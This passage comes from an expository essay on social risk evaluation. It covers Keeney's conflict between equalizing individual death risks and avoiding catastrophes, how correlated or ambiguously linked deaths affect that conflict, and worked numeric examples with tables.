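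In Linnerooth's example of the power plant, a planner with λ above 1 protects the two highly exposed workers. A planner with λ below 1 protects the four residents instead, although this planner also cares about equality and would always choose a lottery over a named victim. (The sudden switch at 1 comes from using squares in both parts. With other functions the planner may prefer to reduce inequality only partly.)

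Keeney's theorem was an impossibility result, but the newer models treat the conflict between the two aims as a question of how to weight them. This helps a planner who was told that the aims can't go together, though it is less useful for deciding about the power plant because the models don't supply a value for λ. Two reasonable people who want equal risks and fear catastrophes may still make opposite choices.

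### Who dies with whom

The formula for W uses only each person's risk and the probability of each death count. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, asked when a planner may ignore all other information, such as who dies with whom. Suppose Ann sometimes dies alone and Bob sometimes dies with Carol and Dan. In an exchange of companions, Ann dies with Carol and Dan a little more often and alone a little less often, while the opposite happens to Bob. This changes neither anyone's risk nor the probability of any death count. As Gajdos and colleagues restate the theorem, a planner with a complete and continuous ranking can rely on risks and death counts alone if and only if the planner is indifferent to all such exchanges.

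The condition greatly reduces the work. A full description of a danger to 100 people requires a probability for every possible set of victims, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ numbers, while the two summaries together require 199.

But people sometimes care about such exchanges. Suppose ten of the 100 people are certain to die, and the population consists of ten families of ten. The planner can draw lots between families, so that one of them dies out, or draw one victim from each family. Everyone's risk is 1/10 and ten people die in both cases. Fishburn and Straffin pointed to this concern, which they called dispersive equity, and Fishburn and Sarin (1991), in *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*, developed it formally. It concerns only how deaths are distributed over groups, not how bad various numbers of deaths are. The two summaries don't contain enough information for a planner to act on a preference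 for either sparing every family from extinction or leaving nine families untouched.

Gajdos and colleagues add a concern about how many others a person dies with, which applies even if there are no families or other groups. Some people believe death is easier to face in company. On that view, it may be better for soldiers to patrol a dangerous area in groups than separately, even if this changes neither any soldier's risk nor the probability of any given number of deaths.

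Their main example is a factory with four shifts. Each shift has a 1/8 chance of an accident that kills everyone present, and at most one accident can happen across the four shifts. Worker 1 works shifts 1 and 2, worker 2 works shift 3, and worker 3 works shift 4. Workers 4 and 5 work the same two consecutive shifts, which the manager has to choose.

| Shifts of workers 4 and 5 | Who might die alone | Who might die with workers 4 and 5 |
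|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | worker 1 (1/4) | worker 2 (1/8), worker 3 (1/8) |
| 1 and 2 | worker 2 (1/8), worker 3 (1/8) | worker 1 (1/4) |
| 2 and 3 | worker 1 (1/8), worker 3 (1/8) | worker 1 (1/8), worker 2 (1/8) |

Each worker's total risk is the same under all three rosters, and so are the chances of no deaths (1/2), one death (1/4) and three deaths (1/4), so the rosters are equally good under Fishburn and Straffin's condition. Gajdos and colleagues think the third is best. It spreads the danger of dying alone more evenly than the first roster, and the danger of dying in a group of three more evenly than the second. Choosing between the first two is harder, because each spreads one of these dangers more evenly and the other less evenly.

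To express such judgements, they add a third term to the two earlier ones:

W = V₁(individual risks) + V₂(death count) + V₃(shared destinies).

To calculate V₃, the planner assesses how evenly people share the probability of dying in a group of exactly k people, for each possible k. The planner then adds up the results, with a weight for each k that reflects how much worse or better it is to die alone than with others. This requires 9,901 numbers for 100 people, far more than 199 but still manageable.

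The third term doesn't resolve the choice between options A, B, C and D. In each of them, individual risks and the death count already determine how likely each person is to die in a group of any given size. A victim always dies alone under B, dies alone with a probability of about 0.37 under C, and never dies alone under D. A planner who hates lonely deaths has a reason to move towards D, the option that a catastrophe-averse planner likes least. More detailed models of fairness can therefore sharpen the conflict.

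### What it costs to value a lottery

If the outcomes of the two options are simply deaths, any planner who ranks B above A breaks the independence axiom. This is more than a minor technical fault, because the planner will also give something up to get the lottery.

With λ = 4, W is −4.96 for condemning one named person and −4 for a lottery that picks two victims out of the 100, since the lottery always kills two people and gives everyone the same risk. The planner would therefore rather draw lots for two deaths than condemn one person. But the planner also agrees that the certain death of any two named people is worse than the certain death of one, so the lottery is sure to turn out worse, whichever two people it picks. A λ below about 3.03 avoids this particular exchange, but a planner with any λ above zero will accept some smaller loss, such as a few injuries, in return for the draw. Fleurbaey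 considers this kind of result more troubling than a violation of expected utility, and bases a different answer to Harsanyi on rejecting it.

Another objection is that a planner who prefers option B to option A should keep drawing forever, which would be unfair. Suppose the lottery picks person 37. Before anyone acts on the result, person 37 has a risk of 1 and everybody else a risk of 0, which is option A. A new lottery would be option B, which the planner prefers, so the planner draws again. The planner has the same reason to redraw after every later draw.

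Fleurbaey reports that Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered this in 1992. They argued that the planner's decisions may depend on the past, and that the planner should calculate people's chances at one relevant time only. Person 37 had the same chance as everyone else when the lottery began, and this remains true after the draw. The reply seems right for lotteries, where the relevant time is obvious, but it is harder to apply to ordinary hazards, where information arrives gradually. Suppose a hundred workers appear to have equal risks until an inspection shows that one of them operates a faulty machine, which the factory can't replace for a month. If the relevant time is before the inspection, that worker had a fair chance and must keep operating the machine. If it is after the inspection, fairness may require the workers to take turns at the machine. The formulas don't specify the relevant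 time, so the planner needs a separate view about when a chance counts.

Broome's own work suggests a more radical reply. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires a random choice among candidates for a good that can't go to all of them, and argues that a utilitarian approach is inadequate. Fleurbaey also attributes to Broome the view that a person's utility can include all considerations of fairness. On this view, dying after a fair draw is a different outcome from dying because the planner picked you. The substitution that turned the coin toss into the condemnation of Ann no longer works, because it replaced one death after a fair draw with another, and condemning Ann is a different outcome from either. The planner can therefore prefer B to A and keep the independence axiom.

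This also removes the need for endless redrawing, since a death that follows one fair draw is already fair. But it makes the axiom much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A planner who can describe outcomes however they like can excuse almost any pattern of choices, so the reply needs some limit on what a description may include. Fleurbaey thinks that having had a chance of winning can qualify because it is a purely personal fact. Even with that limit, the planner with λ = 4 accepts a second death to avoid condemning anyone. Redescribing the outcomes makes this choice consistent, but the planner still has to justify it to the second victim.

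## Does the conflict survive when deaths are linked?

Keeney's proof assumes that deaths are independent, but many disasters kill people together, and a policy that changes people's risks may also change how likely they are to die together. Bernard and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2018) re-examined Keeney's result for linked deaths and found that, with two people, making risks more equal can also make the death count less catastrophic, but only if the policy makes the two less likely to die together.

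### Two people whose risks stay the same

Take two people with risks p₁ and p₂, and let q be the chance that both die. Expected deaths are p₁ + p₂, so once q is known the other chances follow. Exactly one person dies with probability p₁ + p₂ − 2q, and nobody dies with probability 1 − p₁ − p₂ + q. The planner's expected utility is therefore

(1 − p₁ − p₂) × u(0) + (p₁ + p₂) × u(1) + q × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)].

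The bracket also appears in Keeney's proof, and it is negative for a concave u. Every catastrophe-averse planner therefore considers a higher q worse, which means that the death count has become more catastrophic. Its variance, p₁ + p₂ + 2q − (p₁ + p₂)², also rises with q.

The correlation coefficient ρ measures how closely the two deaths are linked, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for independent deaths. It is related to q by

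q = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the individual risks don't change, q can rise only if ρ does. Higher correlation, more frequent joint deaths, a more catastrophic death count and a larger variance then all describe the same change. The first and last rows of this table show the extremes for risks of 1/2 and 1/4.

| How the deaths are linked | No deaths | One | Two | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
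| Never together | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 | 3/16 |
| Independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 | 7/16 |
| Together as often as possible | 4/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 11/16 |

The two people can't die together more often than the less exposed one dies, so q is at most the lower of the two risks. It is at least zero, or p₁ + p₂ − 1 if that is positive. These limits also restrict the correlation. With risks of 1/2 and 1/4, it must lie between about −0.58 and 0.58. It can take every value from −1 to 1 only if both risks are exactly 1/2.

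For small risks, the lower limit on the correlation between deaths is very close to zero. If two people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk, the correlation can't fall below about −0.001. This limit matters little to a planner, because two independent deaths at that level of risk would coincide only once in a million times.

### The critical correlation

Now let a policy transfer an amount of risk t from the more exposed person to the less exposed one. Expected deaths stay the same, so the transfer makes the death count more catastrophic exactly when it raises q. If the deaths are independent before and after, q rises by t(p₁ − p₂ − t), as Keeney found. If the correlation changes from ρ to ρ′, q rises only when ρ′ is above a critical level,

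ρ* = [ρs − t(p₁ − p₂ − t)] / s′.

Here s is √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), and s′ is the same expression with the new risks. If ρ′ equals ρ*, the death count doesn't change, and if ρ′ is lower, the death count becomes less catastrophic.

Suppose two people face risks of 0.8 and 0.3 and the deaths are independent, so both die with probability 0.24. Transferring 0.25 of risk from the first person to the second makes each risk 0.55. If the deaths are still independent, the chance of losing both people rises to 0.55² = 0.3025. Returning it to 0.24 requires a correlation of (0.24 − 0.3025)/0.2475, or about −0.25. With any lower correlation, the transfer equalizes the risks and also makes two deaths less likely than before. The lowest possible correlation, −0.82, would cut the chance of two deaths to 0.10.

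Bernard and colleagues plot this example for four starting correlations. For the full transfer to 0.55 each, their formula gives these critical levels.

| Correlation before | Chance that both die before | Critical correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.76 (lowest possible) | 0.10 | −0.82 (lowest possible) |
| −0.5 | 0.148 | −0.62 |
| 0 | 0.24 | −0.25 |
| 0.33 (highest possible) | 0.30 | −0.01 |

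In the last row, the less exposed person originally dies only when the other does. Even compared with this arrangement, equal and independent risks of 0.55 are slightly more catastrophic, because the two people will often die together by coincidence.

The result is more encouraging for the much smaller risks that public hazards usually involve. Suppose the risks are 0.03 and 0.01, and the less exposed person again dies only when the other does. Both then die with probability 0.01, and the correlation is 0.57. If the planner makes both risks 0.02, the chance of losing both people falls if the correlation is below the critical value of 0.49, so a modest weakening of the link is enough. Making the deaths independent would reduce that chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,500.

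Correlation can be misleading when individual risks change too. In the example with 0.8 and 0.3, suppose the correlation falls from 0 to −0.2 as the risks become equal. The two deaths are then less correlated, yet the chance that both people die rises from 0.24 to about 0.253. Bernard and colleagues also warn against treating the changes in risk and correlation as separate effects, because changing the risks alters the range of possible correlations. Here the highest possible correlation rises from 0.33 to 1. With two people, it is simpler to estimate q directly.

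### One transfer with three results

Bernard and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with two people and eight equally likely states of the world. The first person dies in four states and the second in two, including one state in which both die, so their risks are 1/2 and 1/4 and are independent. The planner then transfers a risk of 1/8 from the first person to the second, so that each dies in three states.

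| Situation | No deaths | One | Two | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| After: one lone death changes hands | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 | −0.07 |
| After: the two never die together | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| After: the two always die together | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 1 |

All three versions of the transfer make individual risks equal. The first leaves the death count unchanged, the second makes it less catastrophic, and the third makes it more catastrophic.

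To keep the number of deaths the same in every state, the planner picks states in which the more exposed person would have died and the other survived, and has the other die instead. This works for any risk transfer between two people, however their deaths are linked at the start. The probability that only the more exposed person dies exceeds the probability that only the other dies by p₁ − p₂, which is at least twice the amount transferred, so there are always enough of these states. But the other person must be able to take the more exposed person's place in exactly those states, which is possible if that person is a night watchman and much harder if they live beside a refinery.

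### Where the conflict remains

Keeney's conclusion holds whenever the correlation stays the same or rises. If the correlation is positive, q rises because the transfer raises both p₁p₂ and the square root that multiplies ρ. If the correlation is negative, the larger square root lowers q, but Bernard and colleagues prove that the rise in p₁p₂ is always bigger. Equalizing the risks therefore makes the death count more catastrophic unless the policy also lowers the correlation between the deaths. Some policies raise it, as when every car gets the same better navigation system and a single software fault could crash them all.

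The conclusion also holds if, after the transfer, the two people die together as often as their new risks allow. The chance of two deaths then equals the lower of the two new risks. This is higher than the lower of the two old risks, which was the most q could have been before the transfer.

In another case, the two people already die together as rarely as possible, so the transfer can't make things less catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues list this among the cases in which deaths become more catastrophic, which is too strong because the death count may stay the same. For example, people with risks of 1/2 and 1/4 who never die together can move to risks of 3/8 each and still never die together.

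The same correction applies when one person is certain to die or certain to be safe. That person's fate can't be correlated with anyone else's, so the chance of two deaths is again at its minimum. One example is the move from a named victim to a fair lottery, which leaves the death count unchanged.

A planner who starts with independent deaths therefore has a harder task than one who starts with a shared danger. Independent risks can become both more equal and less catastrophic only if the new policy makes the deaths negatively correlated, so that one person's death makes the other's less likely. Few natural hazards work that way. With a shared danger, the planner may only need to make the deaths less dependent on a common cause.

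### Larger groups

With more than two people, the meaning of "more linked" becomes unclear. *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions* (Meyer and Strulovici, 2011) compares five definitions of greater interdependence. All five agree for two variables. For three variables only two agree, and for four or more each is strictly stronger or weaker than the others.

Part of the difficulty is that positive and negative dependence are no longer symmetric when there are more than two people. With two people, swapping "dies" and "survives" for one of them turns a positive correlation into a negative one. With three, the same swap reverses that person's correlations with the other two but doesn't change the correlation between those two. Bernard and colleagues remark that if one person's risk is negatively correlated with each of two others, those two must be positively correlated. This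 is true of perfect correlations but not in general. If a lottery picks one victim out of three people, all three pairs are negatively correlated.

The two extremes are still well defined. Suppose a planner gives each person an arc on a wheel with a circumference of 1, and each arc is as long as that person's individual risk. A pointer spins, and everyone whose arc it lands on dies. The positions of the arcs determine how the deaths are linked but don't change anyone's risk.

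The death count is most catastrophic when every arc starts at the same point, because a person with a low risk then dies only when everybody with a higher risk does. It is least catastrophic when the arcs are laid end to end, going round the wheel as many times as needed. The number of arcs covering any two points then differs by at most one, so the number of deaths is always one of two neighbouring whole numbers. If the expected number of deaths is 1.25, for example, one person dies with probability 0.75 and two die with probability 0.25.

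Bernard and colleagues use risks of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, so the expected number of deaths is 5/4. Starting all three arcs together produces no deaths with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4 and three with probability 1/4. The variance is 27/16, compared with 3/16 when the arcs lie end to end.

The least catastrophic distribution of the number of deaths depends only on expected deaths, and any list of individual risks with the same total can achieve it. A planner who controls who dies with whom can therefore equalize the risks and still achieve it. The most catastrophic distribution does depend on the list, and it is worst when the risks are equal, because then either everyone dies or nobody does. This is a serious problem if nobody knows how the deaths are linked.

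Many different arrangements can give the least catastrophic count. In *Extremal negative dependence and the strongly Rayleigh property*, Cossette, Marceau and colleagues (2025) prove that an arrangement does so exactly when each person dies only in the states where the fewest others die. One can therefore look for such an arrangement by taking one person at a time and moving that person's deaths to the states with the fewest other deaths, until no move helps. This always reaches the least catastrophic count when each person either lives or dies, but gives only an approximation when losses vary in size.

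Some people's deaths may remain positively correlated even then. In an example from Cossette and colleagues, three people each have a 2/5 risk of death. Two of them die together with probability 1/5 and each dies alone with probability 1/5, while the third only dies alone. Either one or two people die, so the death count is the least catastrophic possible, but the first two people are more likely to die together than if their deaths were independent. The planner could divide the double deaths equally among the three pairs, which would make every pair negatively correlated without changing the distribution of the death count. Every pair can be as negatively correlated as possible only if expected deaths are at most 1 or at least N − 1.

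Reducing the chance that everybody dies is also no longer the same as making deaths less catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues compare two probability distributions for the number of deaths among three people, each with 1.8 expected deaths. Under the first, one person dies with probability 3/5 and all three die with probability 2/5. Under the second, the chances of zero, two and three deaths are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The second halves the chance that all three die but doubles the chance that at least two die. A planner who objects to every death after the first prefers the first distribution, which averages 0.8 such deaths, compared with 1 under the second. A planner who objects only to the third death prefers the second distribution.

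### Zero correlation is not enough

Keeney's result carries over to a larger group in one special case, when a transfer of risk between two people changes only how often each dies alone and how often those two die together with no one else. The critical correlation for two people still applies then, because everyone else survives in every state whose probability changes. Even independent deaths don't generally meet this condition, because lowering one person's risk also changes how often that person dies with a third person.

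Analysts often describe the links among many risks by listing the correlation of each pair. With three people, Keeney's result can fail even if all these correlations are zero before and after the transfer. Bernard and colleagues' two death counts with 1.5 expected deaths, neither of which is more catastrophic than the other, come from such a transfer. The risks are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2 before it and 1/2 each after it. After the transfer, either two people die or nobody does, and each pair is equally likely to be the victims. Any given pair therefore dies with probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, as if the deaths were independent.

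But the transfer removes a 1/8 chance that all three people die, so some catastrophe-averse planners favor it. If the deaths were fully independent, the transfer would raise the chance of three deaths from 3/32 to 1/8, and no catastrophe-averse planner would favor it. Correlations describe only pairs of deaths, so they leave out how three or more are related.

When deaths are uncorrelated, the variance still rises, because only the individual variances contribute to it and their sum always increases by 2t(p₁ − p₂ − t). Keeney's result therefore holds for a planner who uses u(d) = −d² even when deaths are uncorrelated but not independent, though it need not hold for other catastrophe-averse planners.

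If the transfer also changes how other people's deaths are linked, even the variance can rise or fall. The number of deaths between two people has a variance of at most 1, so a transfer can't change that part of the total by more than 1. The rest of the population can have a much larger effect. If 98 other people each have a risk of 1/100, the variance of their death count can be anything from about 0.02 to about 95. The variance also rises more when the planner moves risk from a person who would die alone to one who would die in a crowd than when the planner moves it between two isolated people.

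### Lotteries, rotation and separate exposures

Suppose that 50 people live in a valley and 50 on the slope above it. A moderate flood, with probability 0.02, would kill everyone in the valley. An extreme flood, with probability 0.01, would kill all 100. Each valley resident has a 0.03 risk of death, each slope resident has a 0.01 risk, and the expected number of deaths is two. Here are some idealized policies that keep it at two.

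| Policy | Individual risks | Variance of the death count |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0.03 and 0.01 | 146 |
| Expose everyone to a single shared danger | 0.02 for all | 196 |
| Draw lots for the houses | 0.02 for all | 146 |
| Make deaths independent, with unequal risks | 0.03 and 0.01 | 1.95 |
| Make deaths independent, with equal risks | 0.02 for all | 1.96 |

The lottery makes everyone's risk equal without changing how many people die in any flood. But this holds only if everyone would be equally vulnerable in the valley. If many slope residents couldn't escape a flood that others would survive, moving them into the valley raises expected deaths.

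Rotation works like a series of lotteries. If an accident kills whoever is operating a machine, the roster determines who dies but not how many accidents happen. The number of deaths stays the same as long as each worker who dies is replaced and newcomers operate the machine as safely as the regular worker.

Rotation can also keep people apart. In *Rotation as Contagion Mitigation*, Ely, Galeotti and Steiner (2020) study schedules in which separate groups come to work on different days during an epidemic. They find that frequent rotation is best if the organization reacts quickly to an infection, and infrequent rotation if it reacts slowly. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that mixing the groups is harmful because it brings sick and healthy people together more often. So a roster that reshuffled the teams each week might spread the danger evenly among the staff while making a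 large outbreak more likely.

Some regulators don't accept rotation as a remedy. Oregon's workplace rule on beryllium, a toxic metal, requires employers to reduce airborne exposure with engineering and work practice controls, and to add respirators where these fall short. *Methods of Compliance*, the relevant part of the Oregon Administrative Rules, forbids employers to meet the exposure limits by moving employees between jobs. One general argument for such a ban is that rotation exposes more people. If a tenth of the exposure carries more than a tenth of the risk, the expected number of deaths is higher when ten workers each receive a tenth than when one worker receives it all.

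Separating the exposures has by far the largest effect in the flood example, reducing the variance from 146 to less than 2. A planner who also equalizes the risks ends up with more equal risks and a lower variance than in the original situation. But once deaths are independent, Keeney's conflict returns. Equal risks give a slightly higher variance than unequal ones (1.96 against 1.95), so a planner who cared only about avoiding catastrophes would separate the exposures and leave the risks unequal.

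## What if nobody knows how the deaths are linked?

A planner often knows individual risks better than the links between them. An engineer may be able to estimate each building's chance of collapse in an earthquake, but how many will collapse together depends on the epicentre, the soil and the alignment of the buildings, which are harder to predict. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, meaning that the evidence doesn't settle what the probabilities are.

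Blanchet and colleagues consider the extreme case of a planner who knows every individual risk but nothing about how the deaths depend on one another. They prove that making the risks more equal always leaves this planner knowing less about the death count.

### The set of possible death counts

A planner who doesn't know how the deaths are linked can't calculate the probability distribution for the number of deaths. But the planner can work with the set of all distributions that some way of linking the deaths could produce without changing anyone's risk. The central theorem is that one list of individual risks is more equitable than another exactly when its set contains the other's.

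The smallest example has two people. In the unequal case, their chances of survival are 0 and 1, so exactly one person dies and the set has a single member. In the equal case, each has a survival chance of 1/2. If the probability that both die is s, the probability that nobody dies is also s, and the probability that exactly one person dies is 1 − 2s. The planner knows only that s lies between 0 and 1/2. At s = 0, exactly one person dies, just as in the unequal case. At s = 1/4, the deaths could be independent. At s = 1/2, either both die or nobody does, with equal probability.

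When only the individual risks are known, equal risks leave the most possibilities open for the number of deaths. *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2022) cites a 2020 proof that, when everyone has the same risk, every distribution with the right expected number of deaths is possible. With 100 people and one expected death, we can draw the number of deaths from any such distribution and then choose that many victims at random, and each person's risk will be 1/100. The possible distributions therefore include options B, C and D and everything in between. The chance of ten or more deaths could be anything from zero to 1 in 10, whereas with independent deaths it is about 1 in 13 million. Under option A, the planner at least knows that exactly one person will die.

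### Shuffling people without changing the total

The proof relies on an argument from *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which studies financial losses with unknown links. One of its examples moves from risks of 0.2 and 0.8 to risks of 0.65 and 0.35. However two people's deaths are linked under the first pair of risks, a random draw unrelated to the hazard could make them swap places with probability 3/4. The first person's risk would become 1/4 × 0.2 + 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.65, and the second person's would become 0.35. The swap changes who dies but not how many, so any death count that was possible before is still possible.

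The same argument works for larger groups, because a random shuffle with suitable probabilities can turn any list of risks into any list that is more equitable. Nobody has to carry out the shuffle, which only shows that the deaths can be linked in a way that gives the new risks and keeps the old death count.

The converse follows from the most catastrophic member of each set, in which a person at low risk dies only when everybody at higher risk does. Equity can't rank the earlier lists 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40, 0.40, 0.20. The probability that all three people die can reach 0.25 under the first list but only 0.20 under the second. But the expected number of deaths after the first death can reach 0.60 under the second list and only 0.50 under the first. Each set therefore has a member that the other lacks. Comparing the limits on expected deaths after the first death, after the second and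 so on gives exactly the ranking by equity.

Keeney compared one death count with another and had to assume the deaths were independent to know what each count would be. Blanchet and colleagues compare everything that could happen under one list of risks with everything that could happen under the other, so they don't need to assume anything about how the deaths are linked. Their conclusion is weaker as a result, because it shows only that equal risks make a more catastrophic death count possible, not that they make one certain or even likely.

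Governments usually distribute money or vaccines, not risks, but the result extends to resources with increasing returns, such as vaccines when a population is close to herd immunity. Equal shares of such resources also raise expected deaths, and for every probability distribution of deaths that unequal shares could produce, equal shares could produce one at least as bad. The argument doesn't cover resources with diminishing returns, which are likely wherever the first spending removes the worst dangers, and there equal shares may save lives.

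### Weighting the worst and best cases

A planner who faces a set of distributions needs a rule for valuing it. Blanchet and colleagues use this one:

value = α × (worst expected utility in the set) + (1 − α) × (best expected utility in the set).

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A planner with α = 1 considers only the worst case, and a planner with α = 0 considers only the best. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces this kind of rule to a February 1951 discussion paper by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The rule needs only the set of distributions. Some other rules average over the set, which requires a probability for each distribution, and there is no standard way to choose those probabilities.

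A planner favours equity if they never prefer a less equitable list of risks, and avoids ambiguity if they never prefer the larger of two sets when one contains the other. Under this rule, a planner favours equity exactly when α = 0 or u is convex, and avoids ambiguity exactly when α = 1 or u is concave. Only a planner who is indifferent to the whole question can both favour equity and avoid ambiguity.

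This happens because, as risks become more equal, the least catastrophic distribution of the death count in the set stays the same while the most catastrophic one gets more extreme. For a catastrophe-averse planner, the most catastrophic distribution is the worst case, so equalizing the risks makes the worst case worse and leaves the best case unchanged. If u is convex, the most catastrophic distribution is instead the best case, so equalizing the risks improves the best case and leaves the worst case unchanged. In the two-person example, u(d) = −d² gives the unequal case a value of −1 and the equal case −1 − α. With u(d) = −√d, the unequal case still has a value of −1, but the equal case has a value of about −0.71 − 0.29α.

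So if a planner gives some weight to both cases, the shape of u determines whether the planner favours equality, and α affects only how much equality matters. When harm is measured by the number of deaths, Keeney's division between convex and concave u therefore holds almost unchanged. Blanchet and colleagues call the attitude to ambiguity the primary determinant, which fits a more demanding test where the planner has to favour equity under every symmetric measure of harm.

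Their numerical example starts with three people whose risks are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and repeatedly moves each risk a fifth of the way towards the average until all three are close to 0.5. The planner's utility is u(d) = −d². The table shows the start and end of the process, with independent deaths added for comparison.

| How the deaths are linked | Risks 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Risks 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
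| Best case | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Independent | −2.68 | −3 |
| Worst case | −2.9 | −4.5 |

In the best case, either one or two people die, however equal the risks are. In the worst case with equal risks, all three die or none do. Equality leaves this planner worse off by 0.32 if the deaths are independent and by 1.6 in the worst case, five times as much.

Blanchet and colleagues also consider a planner who looks only at the worst case but subtracts a penalty for inequality, λ times the sum of the squared gaps from the average risk. With the same penalty and independent deaths, the planner in the earlier formula for W equalized risks completely once λ passed 1. This planner equalizes them only partly, choosing risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 when λ = 10 and there are 1.5 expected deaths among three people. A higher λ narrows the gaps but never closes them, because when the risks are nearly equal, narrowing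 the gaps further hardly reduces the penalty but still makes the worst case worse at a steady rate.

### Is a larger set worse?

Whether the new possibilities in a larger set are good or bad depends on what the planner wants. Suppose the planner cares only about whether anybody dies. The chance of this is at least the highest individual risk and at most the sum of all the risks. Under option A it is 1. If 100 people each have a risk of 1/100, it is between 0.01 and 1, so equal risks can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and even the most pessimistic planner loses nothing. For a planner who cares only that somebody survives, the new possibilities are worse, because the chance that everyone dies is zero under option A but could be as high as 0.01 with equal risks.

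The worst case can also be far-fetched, so the rule is sensible only if the planner puts a sensible set of possibilities into it. With u(d) = −d², the rule gives those 100 equal risks a value of −1 − 99α. A weight of 0.01 on the worst case gives −1.99, the same value as independent deaths, while a weight of 0.5 gives −50.5. If the 100 people live in different towns and the danger is a fall at home, a weight of 0.5 puts half the weight on a disaster in which they all fall on the same day.

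Making risks more equal doesn't always create ambiguity, either. If the planner shuffles people's places at random, as in the proof, everyone's risk becomes more equal and the planner still knows that the number of deaths hasn't changed. The set grows only for someone who knows the new risks but not how they arose. The difficulty comes when a policy changes the hazard itself, for instance by strengthening some buildings and neglecting others, and nobody knows how the new failures will be linked.

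There is some evidence that people dislike not knowing how events are related. Epstein and Halevy (2017), in *Ambiguous Correlation*, offered people bets on two urns, each holding two balls that could be red or black. Some bets depended on the colour of one ball from a single urn, and others on whether balls from the two urns matched. Suppose someone would rather bet on red than on a match, and on black than on a mismatch. No probabilities can justify both choices, since the probabilities of red and black add up to 1, as do those of a match and a mismatch. To detect real preferences, the experimenters varied the prizes between $25 and $26 and looked for people who gave up the extra dollar. *Correlation Concern* (2021) reports that most subjects' choices fitted no probabilistic model of correlation, and that most of those subjects at least weakly preferred the bets that didn't depend on it.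 The subjects were making small bets for themselves, so the results are weak evidence about how a planner should treat other people's lives.

Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, argues that an impartial planner should be neutral towards ambiguity. Suppose either Ann or Bob must die, and the planner can choose who by tossing a coin or drawing from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls. If an unknown chance is worse for a person than a known one, the coin is better for both of them. But exactly one person dies either way, and an impartial planner doesn't mind which, so the two methods should be equally good. Bradley's conditions avoid this contradiction only if unknown chances are no worse for anybody. The planner must then also be neutral towards ambiguity about a danger that Ann and Bob share completely, because it is equally good or bad for both of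 them.

Those conditions also imply that a named person's certain death is as good as a fair lottery to choose who dies. A planner who values equal risks for their own sake must therefore already reject one of the conditions or redescribe the outcomes. A planner who only counts deaths has a harder time avoiding the argument's conclusion.

### What partial knowledge would change

Planners usually know more than the theorem assumes. Blanchet and colleagues leave open which kinds of partial knowledge would preserve their result, but a two-person example shows that the answer depends on what the planner knows. Suppose a policy changes two people's risks of death from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.02 each. The table gives the possible range for the probability that both die.

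| What the planner knows about the link | Risks 0.03 and 0.01 | Risks 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 |
| The correlation isn't negative | 0.0003 to 0.01 | 0.0004 to 0.02 |
| Both die with probability 0.005 at most | 0 to 0.005 | 0 to 0.005 |
| The deaths are independent | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

In the first row, the range for equal risks contains the range for unequal risks, as the theorem requires. If negative correlation is ruled out, equalizing the risks also raises the lower end of the range, so even the best case is worse for a catastrophe-averse planner. But if a firebreak or separate shifts keep the chance of losing both people below 0.005 under either policy, the planner can equalize the risks without adding any ambiguity. The last row is Keeney's case. More information therefore doesn't necessarily ease the conflict, but a firm limit on how often people die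 together can remove it.

With larger groups, the planner may know only that every pair of deaths is independent. This determines the variance of the total, as *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) explains. In the earlier example, where three people's risks change from 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to 1/2 each, the variance rises, so no distribution of total deaths is possible both before and after the change. The chance that all three die is between 1/16 and 1/8 before the change and between 0 and 1/4 after it. Equalizing the risks might therefore eliminate the worst outcome or make it more likely than it could have been before. A planner with u(d) = −d² faces no ambiguity, but one who mainly fears losing all three must decide how much weight to give each end of the range.

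More data on pairs can be hard to use. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) studies this kind of problem in the abstract, with known probabilities for certain pairs of events, and finds that calculating the tightest limits on the total is generally intractable for large groups unless P = NP. The estimates can also contradict each other. For example, three people might each have a risk of 1/2, while separate estimates suggest that no two of them ever die together. Each estimate is plausible for its own pair, but together they imply 1.5 expected deaths from a hazard that never kills more than one person.

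## Which rules for judging social welfare avoid catastrophes?

So far the planner has judged a risk mainly by counting deaths, sometimes with a penalty for unequal risks. Economists more often combine everyone's well-being into one score, using a formula called a social welfare function. Several of the best-known formulas can't express catastrophe aversion. They give the same score to a danger that kills people together and one that kills them separately, as long as each person's risk is the same in both.

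### Three coin tosses

Rheinberger and Treich compare five rules on a two-person example like the one Diamond used against Harsanyi. In each of three cases, a fair coin decides what happens to Ann and Bob.

- Shared fate: both live on heads and both die on tails.
- Lottery: Ann lives and Bob dies on heads, and the reverse happens on tails.
- Named victim: Ann lives and Bob dies, whichever side comes up.

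These are two-person versions of options D, B and A. Shared fate is the most catastrophic option, and the named victim option is the only one in which the two people face unequal risks. A planner who wants to equalize risks and avoid catastrophes should therefore rank the lottery first.

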